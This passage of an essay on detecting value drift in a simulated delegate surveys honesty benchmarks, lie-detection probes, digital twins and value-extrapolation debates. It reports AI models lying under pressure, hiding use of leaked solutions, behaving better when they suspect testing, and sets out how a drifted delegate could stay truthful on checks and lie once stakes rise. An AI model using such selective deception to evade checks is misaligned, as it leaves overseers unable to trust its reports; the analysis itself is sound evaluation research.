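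Training worked better when the model was no longer the one facing temptation and instead gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This improved the test results just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and it also improved the audit results. Good conduct can therefore carry over to new situations, but a good score on situations close to the training examples is weak evidence that it has.

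Something similar could happen with planted tasks. In the earlier example with a coupled share of one half, passing 50 tasks lowered the chance of drift from 20% to about 11%. If the checker coached every failing delegate until it passed, without changing its values, all 10,000 delegates would have clean records, and the chance that a given delegate had drifted would be 20% again.

A fixed set of checks can also be too narrow from the start. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions. Domingues and colleagues asked models trained on insecure code these questions and found no misaligned answers, although their larger test showed a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination. Models trained on one set of bad mathematical answers also passed the eight questions but had shifted by 0.31 towards deception.

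A checker therefore has another reason to vary the planted tasks, and should also replace them regularly and keep some that nobody ever uses to correct the delegate. Kutasov and colleagues discovered the limits of their first method because they had separate audits, which measured conduct by standards they trusted. The checker of a value delegate has no such standard for the delegate's conclusions about value, and could keep finding no errors on the planted tasks long after those tasks had stopped being informative.

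## Honesty probes and the delegate that lies selectively

Honesty is easier to test than most values, because a checker can compare what the delegate says with recorded facts. It is also the most useful value to test, because an honest delegate's other values are easier to examine. If a delegate has drifted but stayed honest, a checker can ask what it cares about now, what it used to care about and what happened in between. The original person could then judge whether the change was an improvement. If the delegate is dishonest, the checker can put very little trust in its answers to these questions, however well it does on theorems.

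### Drifted delegates, honest and dishonest

A drifted delegate may be honest and aware of the drift, honest but unaware of it, or dishonest. What an honesty probe reveals depends on which of these it is.

Suppose a delegate has stopped caring about suffering after two hundred years alone, and knows it. If it is honest, it will pass the probes, which gives the checker a reason to believe its answer to a direct question about its values. It may not call the change drift, and might say it has finally understood that suffering never mattered. But it will also admit that the change began with loneliness rather than an argument, and the original would need to know that to reject the change.

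A delegate that is honest but unaware of its drift passes the same probes, and then sincerely tells the checker that its values haven't changed. People often assume they have always held their present opinions, and a delegate with thousands of years of memories could easily make the same mistake. The checker would do better to ask it specific questions, such as how much a stranger's pain should count against the beauty of a proof. An honest delegate will give its current view whether or not it knows the view is new, and the checker can compare that with the original's view.

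A dishonest delegate will claim that nothing has changed, and a probe exposes it only if it also lies on the probe. A delegate that lies whenever the truth is inconvenient will probably fail eventually, but one that lies only on questions about value will pass every time.

In the earlier group of 10,000 delegates, 2,000 had drifted. Suppose that 1,000 of these are honest and aware of it, 500 are honest but unaware, and 500 are dishonest. For simplicity, suppose also that no faithful delegate fails a probe or wrongly reports drift. If the checker asks all the delegates whether their values have changed in a way the original would reject, the 1,000 honest and aware ones say yes. Among the 9,000 who say no, 1,000 have drifted, so the chance of drift falls from 20% to about 11%. If honesty probes then expose 400 of the 500 liars, it falls to 7%. Most of the 600 remaining drifted delegates are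 honest, so further honesty probes would not find them.

### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

A false answer can be a lie or an honest mistake, as with the coding agents whose reports overstated their work. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in a way that separates the two. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends someone else to accept. It counts an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when not pressured to lie and answers related questions consistently.

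Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that the researchers can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model about the fact in a neutral way, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers agree, they record them as the model's belief.
2. Separately, they give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, for example by having it write something that would be more persuasive with a different figure.
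3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the two. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied. The researchers record evasive answers and missing beliefs separately.
4. They compare the belief with the truth, which gives a score for accuracy.

The true figure in the poverty example was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally but 4% under pressure is dishonest, even though its neutral answer is accurate. If it gives 4% both times, it is honest but wrong.

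No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, according to the paper's text, although its full results put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 47.6%. Ten leading models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples. A delegate that answers an awkward question truthfully once may therefore still lie if a checker asks it again.

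Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train them. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of this fall comes from the way the score works, because a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have, and small models often have no consistent belief. The smallest Llama model tested lied on only 13.1% of examples, but it was explicitly honest on only 13.9%. On the rest, it was evasive or had no belief. When the researchers left out examples where a model had no belief, the decline in honesty weakened. On the stricter score, which required a model to avoid lying in all ten attempts, the decline disappeared. The safer conclusion is that more capable models were no more honest.

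Two further results suggest that the test measures something like a value. The researchers had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and calculated how strongly each model preferred the honest ones. Models with a stronger preference lied less, with a correlation of about −0.52 even on the less favourable way of counting. The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its answers were true. Its replies agreed with the test's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

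A checker could adapt this method for a delegate. It might ask in an ordinary conversation how long the delegate has worked on a certain theory, ask again later when a truthful answer would end the project, and check both answers against the simulation's logs. The checker could also compare the two answers with each other, which requires no answer key. This would work for questions about value too, although MASK itself leaves out matters of opinion. A delegate that praises kindness to one listener and dismisses it to another is misleading at least one of them, whichever view is right.

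Neutral conditions are hard to find. The pressure in MASK comes from a prompt, which the researchers can remove. But a drifted delegate that wants to keep its job has a reason to lie whenever anyone asks about its values, so it may give the same false answer in both conversations.

### Newer results

Scores on MASK have since risen a great deal. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses 500 unpublished examples, has a top score of 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.33%. Comparing these figures directly with the 46% above would overstate the improvement, because the leaderboard counts every response that isn't a lie as honest, including evasions and cases where the model has no belief. The February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% on the same measure.

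The improvement is uneven. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for a programming model and most of the models it was compared with, but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty, and stronger reasoning did not ensure honesty. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, describes seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern of lower honesty with more compute, but two of the most accurate were far more honest than the pattern predicts. Developers can apparently train a model to be both capable and honest, but making a model more capable isn't enough to make it honest.

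A newer model can also score lower on honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model had a lower honesty rate on MASK than other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. It more readily followed instructions to make false claims, such as that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised these claims as false but made them anyway, partly because it judged them to be low-harm.

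Other tests in the same document gave different results. An automated audit, with about 4,100 investigations of each model, found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But when Anthropic gave it programming problems whose solutions were already in the files, 70.1% of the time it used the leaked solution without telling the user. MASK would not count this omission as lying, because it covers only false statements.

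*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines another kind of dishonesty, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a faulty answer. Across nine models, the rate of such answers did not correlate significantly with the rate of lying on MASK (r = −0.27). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.5, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible.

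A delegate may have a more unified character than a language model, but it could still lie selectively, as people do. Someone who keeps scrupulous accounts may lie to spare a friend's feelings. A checker should therefore use probes that tempt the delegate to mislead in several ways, including by leaving something out.

### Reading honesty from the inside

Researchers also use "honesty probe" to mean a simple program that tells a model's honest answers from its deceptive ones using the model's internal activity. To train the program, they record this activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, while the model gives answers they know to be honest or deceptive. The program usually multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags any total above a threshold.

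In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as hiding insider trading. The probe scored a random deceptive response above a random honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the situation. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. At the same 1% rate, 950 honest answers from a delegate would produce nine or ten false alarms.

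To measure such accuracy, researchers need cases where they know the model is lying. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), Anthropic compared techniques in five settings with models that were dishonest in known ways. In one, the researchers trained a model to follow a secret rule and deny doing so. This resembles a delegate hiding a change in its aims more closely than an ordinary factual lie does.

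By 2026, researchers could also translate some of a model's internal activity into sentences. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave these translations to another Claude model, which looked for places where they differed from what Mythos 5.1 had written. In some cases, Mythos 5.1 seemed to regard a caveat as important but left it out of its answer. Anthropic mostly examined records that its monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of Mythos 5.1, so the findings don't show how often the method is right.

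Changing a model's internal activity can make it more honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), such a change raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest for lies about known facts and smaller when the model had to avoid inventing statistics. Doing the same to a delegate would be risky, because it would alter the mind that the checker is trying to keep faithful.

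A simulated brain would in one way be easier to read than a living one, because the checker could record every simulated cell, while a scanner detects only coarse patterns of activity. But the checker would need many examples of this particular delegate telling the truth and lying. These could come from games that involve bluffing, but a bluff at cards may look very different from a lie that the delegate thinks is morally necessary.

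The reader would also go out of date, because a simulated brain's connections change as it learns, whereas a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it. A reader trained on the delegate's first week might not work in year 5,000, and the checker would need fresh examples of known lies to find out. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a delegate that has drifted without knowing it, because that delegate believes what it says. A lie detector would mainly be useful against the selective liar, which probes based on behaviour are least likely to catch.

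### Telling the truth until it matters

The economist Joel Sobel modeled selective lying in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). A listener repeatedly takes advice from an informant who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. The listener does not know which, but learns after each round whether the advice was true. Some rounds matter more than others. A friend tells the truth. An enemy may also tell the truth while little is at stake, because one lie would end the listener's trust, and then lie in a round important enough to justify losing that trust.

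Suppose a delegate answers 50 small questions and then a large one. On each small question, the checker gains 1 point by acting on a true answer and loses 1 by acting on a lie. On the large question, the gain is 100 points and the loss is 900. A drifted delegate gains whatever the checker loses, and vice versa. After one lie, the checker ignores everything else the delegate says.

A drifted delegate that lies on the first small question gains only 1 point. Telling the truth 50 times loses it 50 points, but it then gains 900 if the checker believes its answer to the large question, so it answers the small questions truthfully.

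Suppose the checker starts with a 20% chance of drift and assumes that a drifted delegate would lie on one small question in ten. After 50 true answers, Bayes' rule gives a 0.13% chance of drift, and the checker expects to gain about 99 points by acting on the large answer. But every drifted delegate would in fact have given 50 true answers too, so the chance of drift is still 20%. Acting has an 80% chance of gaining 100 points and a 20% chance of losing 900, for an average loss of 100. With these stakes, acting makes sense only if the chance of a lie is below 10%.

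The checker trusted the delegate too much because the truthful record consisted of answers on which an enemy had no good reason to lie. A longer record of the same kind would make the mistake worse, since the calculated chance of drift would keep falling while the real chance stayed the same.

Ignoring the record isn't stable either. If the checker never acted on large answers, a drifted delegate would gain nothing by waiting and would lie on the small questions. A truthful record would then be good evidence that the delegate hadn't drifted, and the checker would have a reason to act on it. With only one small question before the large one, the two strategies balance when a drifted delegate lies on the small question about 56% of the time and the checker acts on the large answer only once in 450 cases. A true answer to the small question then lowers the chance of drift from 20% to exactly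 10%, where the checker is indifferent between acting on the large answer and ignoring it. One true answer can therefore support very little trust on a question hundreds of times as important.

The example is a worst case, because a real delegate would seldom want the exact opposite of what the original wants. One that has drifted slightly still shares most of the original's aims, so it gains less by lying. It may also be honest out of habit rather than strategy. However, the enemy in Sobel's model has to help the listener to build a reputation, because every truth it tells is useful to them. A delegate that recognised planted questions could build trust without helping the checker, who already knows the answers.

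Checkers can make a probe more informative by raising the apparent gain from lying. For instance, they could plant a checkable fact in what looks like the project's decisive question. A hostile delegate that believed the question was decisive would have no reason to wait for a later chance to lie. But the delegate might suspect that a more important question is still to come. In Christiano's construction, one always is until the delegate returns its final number, after which it has no further use for a reputation for honesty.

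Selective lying would not be a problem if the informant had no stake in the result. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training an AI that predicts the consequences of actions without preferring any of them. Such a system might help a checker predict the consequences of a delegate's advice, but it could not replace the delegate, whose job is to decide which consequences are desirable.

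### Lying without noticing the test

A delegate that lies selectively could pass every planted task without suspecting that any existed. Planted tasks have definite answers, unlike questions about value, so the delegate could pass them by being truthful about facts and still use its answers about value to promote its own aims.

Language models already lie about some subjects and not others. In one of Anthropic's five settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user wanted to misuse the information. Mythos 5.1 went along with falsehoods that it judged harmless. In both cases, the likely consequences of the answer seem to have influenced the model, and neither kind of lie requires a model to think it is being tested. A delegate could be honest about its logs and proofs, yet feel justified in lying about its values to protect a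 conclusion it thinks is right.

Planted tasks work best when the worker can't tell them from the rest, so a delegate that recognises the checks has a further advantage. Using data from a real crowdsourcing site, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that workers acting together can identify hidden test questions when the pool is small, even if the questions are randomised. Good test questions take effort to write, so a delegate's checker would probably have a small pool too.

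Language models often recognise tests too. In 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, that model showed such awareness about 13% of the time, far more than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model sometimes behaved worse, but still at least as well as earlier Claude models, so the awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that the model behaves better when it recognises a test because the test reminds it of its ethical principles. A faithful delegate might also take more care when it thinks someone is watching, and so do better on planted tasks than on others without intending to deceive.

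Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A delegate with something to hide would have a reason to keep such suspicions quiet. It would also need little evidence to become suspicious. The original may well have read about planted checks before being copied, and erasing the delegate's memory of earlier tests would not remove that knowledge.

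## Predicting the original person's answers

An honest delegate will tell the checker what it values now, but the checker needs something to compare this with. The obvious choice is a record of the original person's opinions from before the copying. A planted check that asks the delegate to predict what is in that record is closer to questions of value than one that uses a theorem, but it still doesn't test whether the delegate shares those opinions.

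### Knowing an opinion and holding it

Suppose the checker wants to know the delegate's views on octopus farming. It could ask how many countries had banned the practice when the original was copied, whether the original thought octopus farming was wrong, or whether octopus farming is wrong. The checker can look up the first two answers, and a well-informed delegate will get both right whatever its values. Only the third question depends on the delegate's own values, and the checker has no correct answer to compare its response with.

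A drifted delegate would still do very well at predicting the original person's answers, because it used to hold the same values. Similarly, someone who leaves a strict church at forty can usually still explain what it teaches about divorce, which passages its members quote, and what the pastor would tell an unhappy couple. They would do very well on a test of their former beliefs, and might describe them more accurately than some people who still hold them.

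Language models are a more extreme example, because they can predict the opinions of people they have never been. Researchers build a *digital twin* by giving a model information about a real person and telling it to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes digital twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an automated interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were.

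In the current version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 plays every participant. Given a person's interview and survey answers, except the ones it had to predict, it matched 72.8% of their responses to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers when asked again. The model came this close even though it can't hold the values of a thousand people who disagree about religion and politics. A delegate could likewise predict the original person's opinions very well without sharing any of them.

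### The sealed-answer test

The checker learns more by asking for a prediction and an opinion on the same question. Suppose the original answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions before the copying and seals the answers. Three thousand years into its work, the delegate receives each question twice, several years apart. On one occasion the checker asks what the original answered, and on the other it asks what the delegate thinks now. The results might look like this:

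| | Own view matches the original's answer | Own view differs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 66 questions | 26 questions |
| Prediction wrong | 3 questions | 5 questions |

On 66 questions, the delegate predicted the original's answer correctly and gave the same answer as its own view. This suggests that it remembers the original's position and still agrees with it. A dishonest delegate could produce the same result by presenting its prediction as its own opinion, so these answers are reassuring only if the checker has other reasons to think the delegate is honest.

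On 26 questions, the delegate knows what the original person thought and now disagrees, like the convert. Because the delegate is aware of the change, the checker can ask it why. The score can't show whether the reason is good. The delegate may have learned something new about octopuses or stopped caring about them.

On five questions, the delegate has changed its view and wrongly predicts the original's answer. Each question has only two possible answers, so the delegate is attributing its own present view to the original. It is honest but unaware that it has changed. This is the most worrying result in the table, because a delegate that hasn't noticed a change can't have considered whether the change was an improvement.

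On the remaining three questions, the delegate agrees with the original but predicts that the original would have disagreed, so it wrongly thinks it has changed its mind. This is more likely a fault of memory than of values. If it happened often, though, the checker would have less reason to trust the delegate's account of how its other opinions developed.

Some differences will be noise. If the original were as inconsistent as Park and colleagues' participants, a perfectly faithful copy would answer about 20 of the 100 questions differently after two weeks. The 31 changed views in the table are probably more than chance would produce, but 25 would not be clear evidence of drift. The original could reduce the noise by answering every question several times before being copied. The checker could then drop the questions whose answers varied, but these may include the ones on which the original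 was most undecided and most wanted a delegate's help.

The delegate remembers answering the questions and might write down its answers on the first day in case they are useful later. It could then predict all 100 correctly, however much its values had drifted. If the original is still alive, the checker can prevent this by having them answer new questions shortly after the copying, because the delegate will have no memory of those answers. But in Christiano's construction, the delegate could use its unlimited computer to simulate the original and ask the simulation the new questions.

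### What the numbers from digital twins mean

Because a faithful copy would often disagree with the sealed answers, the checker can't just wait for a failure, as it can with theorems. A copy as consistent as the participants would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching all 50 sealed answers. The checker has to compare scores instead, and they may be close. On 50 questions like those in the General Social Survey, the participants would match about 40 of their own earlier answers, while the model imitating them would match about 36. If the questions were independent and equally hard, the imitator would do at least as well as the real person about a quarter of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction would take more than 400 questions.

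A simulation may also score well only because the original person gave common answers. In Park and colleagues' sample, always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. The twins' 72.8% was about two thirds of the way from that baseline to people's own consistency of 79.5%, which is less impressive than comparing 72.8% directly with 79.5% suggests. A checker should favour sealed questions on which the original disagreed with most people.

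Other results show how much the choice of comparison matters. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public collection of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. On questions held back for testing, twins built from it predicted people's answers 87% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how they felt about employers using algorithms to choose staff.

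Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. For example, a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins that knew only 14 demographic facts about the person, such as age, income and religion, averaged 0.746, and the model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The full set of answers helped the twins tell people apart, but the correlation between their answers and the people's was only about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone.

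Park and colleagues' best twins agreed with the person more often than with a generic simulation, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic one. The two teams used different models and measures, so it is hard to say why their results differed. One likely reason is that many of the General Social Survey questions Park and colleagues used resemble things the participants had already discussed in their interviews. They estimated that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four more. Peng and colleagues used many unfamiliar situations. If this is the reason, a checker should include some unfamiliar questions too, because a delegate could answer the familiar ones from a few well-remembered opinions.

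*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates the correlation across people on one question from the correlation across questions for one person. Only the second can be calculated for a single delegate. It shows whether the delegate reproduces the original person's pattern of opinions, such as being strict about promises and relaxed about property, but it could miss a shift that made every opinion slightly harsher.

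### From facts and traits to values

The twin studies suggest that accuracy of one kind doesn't reliably carry over to another, so a delegate that is right about facts, or about the original's personality, may still be wrong about the original's values.

Factual knowledge sometimes made Peng and colleagues' twins worse at imitating people. On questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, unlike the people they represented. The twins' predictions tracked differences between people better on cognitive and personality questions than on political ones, and worse where some answers were more socially acceptable than others. The twins also differed from the real participants on the sorts of subject where a value delegate has to speak for one particular person. They were more inclined to think that people are fair and can be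 trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare.

Park and colleagues' twins predicted personality well. Their estimates of five broad traits correlated with the participants' own scores at 0.86, compared with 0.95 when the participants repeated the test. The twins were worse at predicting choices in economic games, where people decided how much money to share, invest in a stranger or contribute to a group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the group's average choice for each person was off by 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money, and more information about the person didn't correct this.

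One possible explanation, which Park and colleagues raise, is that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A delegate would have an advantage because it would begin with the original's habits and feelings as well as their stated opinions. But a sealed record of opinions alone would also fail to show how the original acts on them. The original could partly fix this by also recording real choices, such as how much they gave to charity in a bad year and which friend they refused to help.

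These figures are averages over many questions and people, and they come from language models making predictions from records. A simulated brain would make different mistakes. The results still show that someone can know a person's traits and general outlook well but be wrong about what that person would choose, so a checker should score the two separately.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) describes a situation similar to the checker's, in which researchers have only some of the human answers they wanted and hope digital twins can supply the rest. It uses the available answers to estimate how closely the twins match people, and from this whether the twins can make up for the missing answers. This is sensible when the missing answers are of the same kind as the available ones. Sealed answers can calibrate predictions of what the original thought on the day of the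 copying, but nobody has a recorded answer showing what the original would have thought after three thousand years of good reflection.

In *Work Agents*, a survey published in October 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues call for separate evidence on the quality of the professional work an agent does on somebody's behalf and on its personal fidelity, meaning how well it represents that person's judgement. Two competent analysts may recommend different forecasts from the same records because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts could meet professional standards, although only one is what the represented analyst would have said. A faithful imitation may also reproduce that analyst's mistakes. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the agent's decisions with the person's own on new cases, when both have comparable information.

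This separation closely matches the one between competence fidelity and value fidelity, but the proposed comparison is harder to make for a delegate because the original person can't spend three thousand years thinking. An analyst can read the same new records as the agent and give an opinion the same afternoon.

### Why a changed answer is hard to interpret

The original person wanted a delegate in case some of their own answers were wrong, so the checker should hope that some answers change, but has to distinguish improvements from drift.

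*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known statement of what the changes are for. It proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. A delegate would attempt something similar for one person.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as part of what Fred really wants.

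In both examples, something Fred already cares about justifies the change. Other changes are less clear. The discussion under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition) includes a dispute about acquired tastes, such as beer, which most people dislike at first but some come to enjoy. One participant argued that someone who avoids beer and someone who has learned to like it can both be content with their preferences without either being mistaken. Another replied that tastes depend on hidden beliefs about what is good for us, so people with enough understanding would end up with the same tastes. If the second view also holds for moral values, thorough reflection corrects its own errors and there is less reason to fear drift. But nobody has shown this, so a checker can't rely on it.

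The order in which a delegate learns things may matter too. A commenter on coherent extrapolated volition pointed out that a person might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after hearing a hundred stories about people mistreating each other. All of these stories could be true, so "knowing more" doesn't specify a single outcome, because somebody has to choose what the delegate reads first.

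The sealed-answer test can't distinguish between these changes. Whether a delegate has found out where the diamond is, overcome an old hatred, acquired a taste or read too many depressing stories, it will predict the original's answer correctly and give a different one of its own. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that Yudkowsky's proposal lacks a theory of what in a person can become wise. We could use such a theory to sort the 26 changed answers, but without one the checker has to look at how each change came about.

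### Mahatma Armstrong

Looking at each change separately may not be enough either. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a version of Armstrong who wants to be more altruistic and improves in stages. It first extends its concern equally to all sentient creatures. The line between sentient and non-sentient life is blurred, so it comes to care about all living things, and later about objects. By the seventh stage it dislikes the destruction of anything it values, and it finally destroys all life, presumably because living things constantly destroy other things. Each version has reasons for the next step, but the first Armstrong would reject the result.

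Armstrong called the example purely illustrative, but readers criticised its details. One thought that a more intelligent Armstrong would notice that the fifth version's aim of valuing all worthwhile things is circular. Another said that caring about everything alive doesn't require caring about everything equally. Readers disagreed about where the sequence goes wrong. One blamed the first step, arguing that "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values. Another blamed the last step because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them.

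Yudkowsky suggested showing the sequence to the AI as an example of what not to do, and imagined the AI asking which transition was the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibited it. Nobody in the discussion had a convincing answer. Another reader continued the joke by having the human ask to be made a little smarter first, and the AI ask for a rule to determine which upgrades are safe.

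Armstrong's later essay, *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, explains why the problem is more general than the example. Many schemes for improving values stop when the latest version of the person sees no reason to change further. This condition doesn't depend on where the process began or how it got there, so even slight pressure in one direction can move the values arbitrarily far from where they started. A small number of endpoints is a possible warning sign. If trillions of different starting points all lead to one of a thousand endpoints, the process is probably determining the result more than the person's initial values are. But one reader objected that there may be far fewer satisfactory moral views than unsatisfactory ones, in which case a good process would also lead many people to the same few endpoints.

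The sealed-answer test would reveal the drift in this story, provided the later versions were honest. They would all remember what the first one believed, so their predictions would stay correct while more and more of their own opinions changed. However, a person making real moral progress could produce the same record. One reader imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who refused to recognise the rights of black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. He correctly predicted where the argument led, but he was wrong to treat that as an objection.

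That reader concluded that the first version should have no vote on the outcome before hearing all the arguments. Armstrong argues that if a destination is good, we should be able to recognise now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. Both have a point, but the consequences of being wrong are different. If the delegate concludes that somebody should be freed, waiting for the original to understand why prolongs an injustice. If it concludes that all life should be destroyed, acting without the original's agreement can't be undone. Armstrong's standard therefore seems right for drastic and irreversible actions, but too strict for the delegate's opinions in general.

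### Fixed answers

The original person could declare a few answers fixed, and the checker would treat any change in them as a failure. This turns a small part of the value test into planted tasks with an answer key. Fixing "Do not destroy all life" would have stopped the last Armstrong, but none of the earlier ones.

People may need fewer fixed answers than they expect. For one reader of Armstrong's essay on stopping conditions, values could change a great deal without becoming bad. This reader would not accept any change in wanting less intense suffering. The reader also valued literature, nature and democracy, but would not mind if distant descendants replaced them all with something incomprehensible, as long as those descendants were happy.

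The original person's answers could make a mistake permanent. A Roman slave owner might have listed the right to own slaves among the things no reasonable person could question, and a delegate bound by that answer could never correct it. Prohibitions on extreme outcomes seem safer than positive ideals, since even a badly mistaken person is probably right not to want a universe full of torture chambers.

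Fixed answers also allow any change the original didn't think to exclude. A delegate might keep the words and change what they apply to, for instance by still holding that needless suffering is wrong while concluding that hardly anyone really suffers. The checker would have to fix answers about particular cases as well as principles. Another proposal in the discussion of individual CEVs is to let the later self remove a safeguard if it can persuade the earlier self to agree. This would give the Roman a way to change the fixed answers, but the person who suggested it recognised that a cleverer, evil later self might also be persuasive.

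### Limits on the rate of change

Sudden changes in values are suspicious, so the checker could limit how quickly the delegate's opinions may change. If it allowed one of the 100 sealed answers to change every century, it would catch a copying fault that altered 30 of them in a week. But the delegate could still change all 100 over ten thousand years without breaking the limit. The rule would allow two hundred years of loneliness to slowly reduce the delegate's sympathy, and it would forbid reasonable changes that happen quickly. For example, someone who learns that fish feel pain may revise ten opinions about fishing, farming and pets in one afternoon.

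How often the checker compares the delegate with the original affects which problems it finds. If it compares them after a short time, it catches a change with an obvious bad side effect before the change does much harm. Changes that accumulate slowly show up only when it compares the delegate with the starting point after a long time.

A limit on the total distance would stop the slow kind of drift as well. One reader of *Mahatma Armstrong* suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and their improved self, and increasing the number if the improved self approved. Armstrong preferred a penalty that grows with distance from the starting values, which requires some way of measuring distance. In the discussion of the stopping essay, Armstrong suggested comparing what happens when different values are in charge. If U stands for the original's values and V for the delegate's,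 the distance is

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U).

Here E_U(U) is how good the world would be by the original's standards if an agent pursued the original's values, and E_V(U) is how good it would be by the same standards if the agent pursued the delegate's values. Suppose the original would give the first world 100 points. A delegate whose only change was losing interest in opera might produce a world worth 99, at a distance of 1, while one that cared only about mathematical elegance might produce a world worth 0, at a distance of 100. This distance is a better measure than the number of changed answers because changes that don't matter to the original don't increase it.

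The checker can't calculate the measure without knowing the original's values in full. The measure also counts every correction of a serious moral error as a large loss. For example, a delegate that abolished slavery would have drifted very far by the standards of a Roman who thought slavery essential to a good society.

### A required explanation for each change

The checker could instead let the delegate change an answer if it gives a reason that the original accepts. This rule comes closest to the definition of value drift, which depends on what the original would think if fully informed.

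Yudkowsky's proposal includes a rough scale for how hard such a change would be to explain. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, their present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought people helping a friend should stay at the short end, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should treat his disagreement as final.

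A checker that accepted only short-distance changes would reject much of what makes a delegate worth having, since three thousand years of work should produce some conclusions that nobody could explain in an afternoon. It would also reject some changes that come from experience. One reader of *Mahatma Armstrong* observed that people can extrapolate only so far from experiences they haven't had. A parent may be unable to explain to their childless former self why their priorities changed, even though the change is good.

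The rule would also miss some drift. Another reader suggested simulating an argument between the first and the seventh Armstrong and accepting the seventh one's values if the first was convinced. Others asked whether hypnosis and clever manipulation would count as convincing. Ruling these out requires a definition of fair persuasion, and the later self may disagree with the original about what is fair. A fresh copy of the original could review the delegate's reasons, but it could be misled in the same way.

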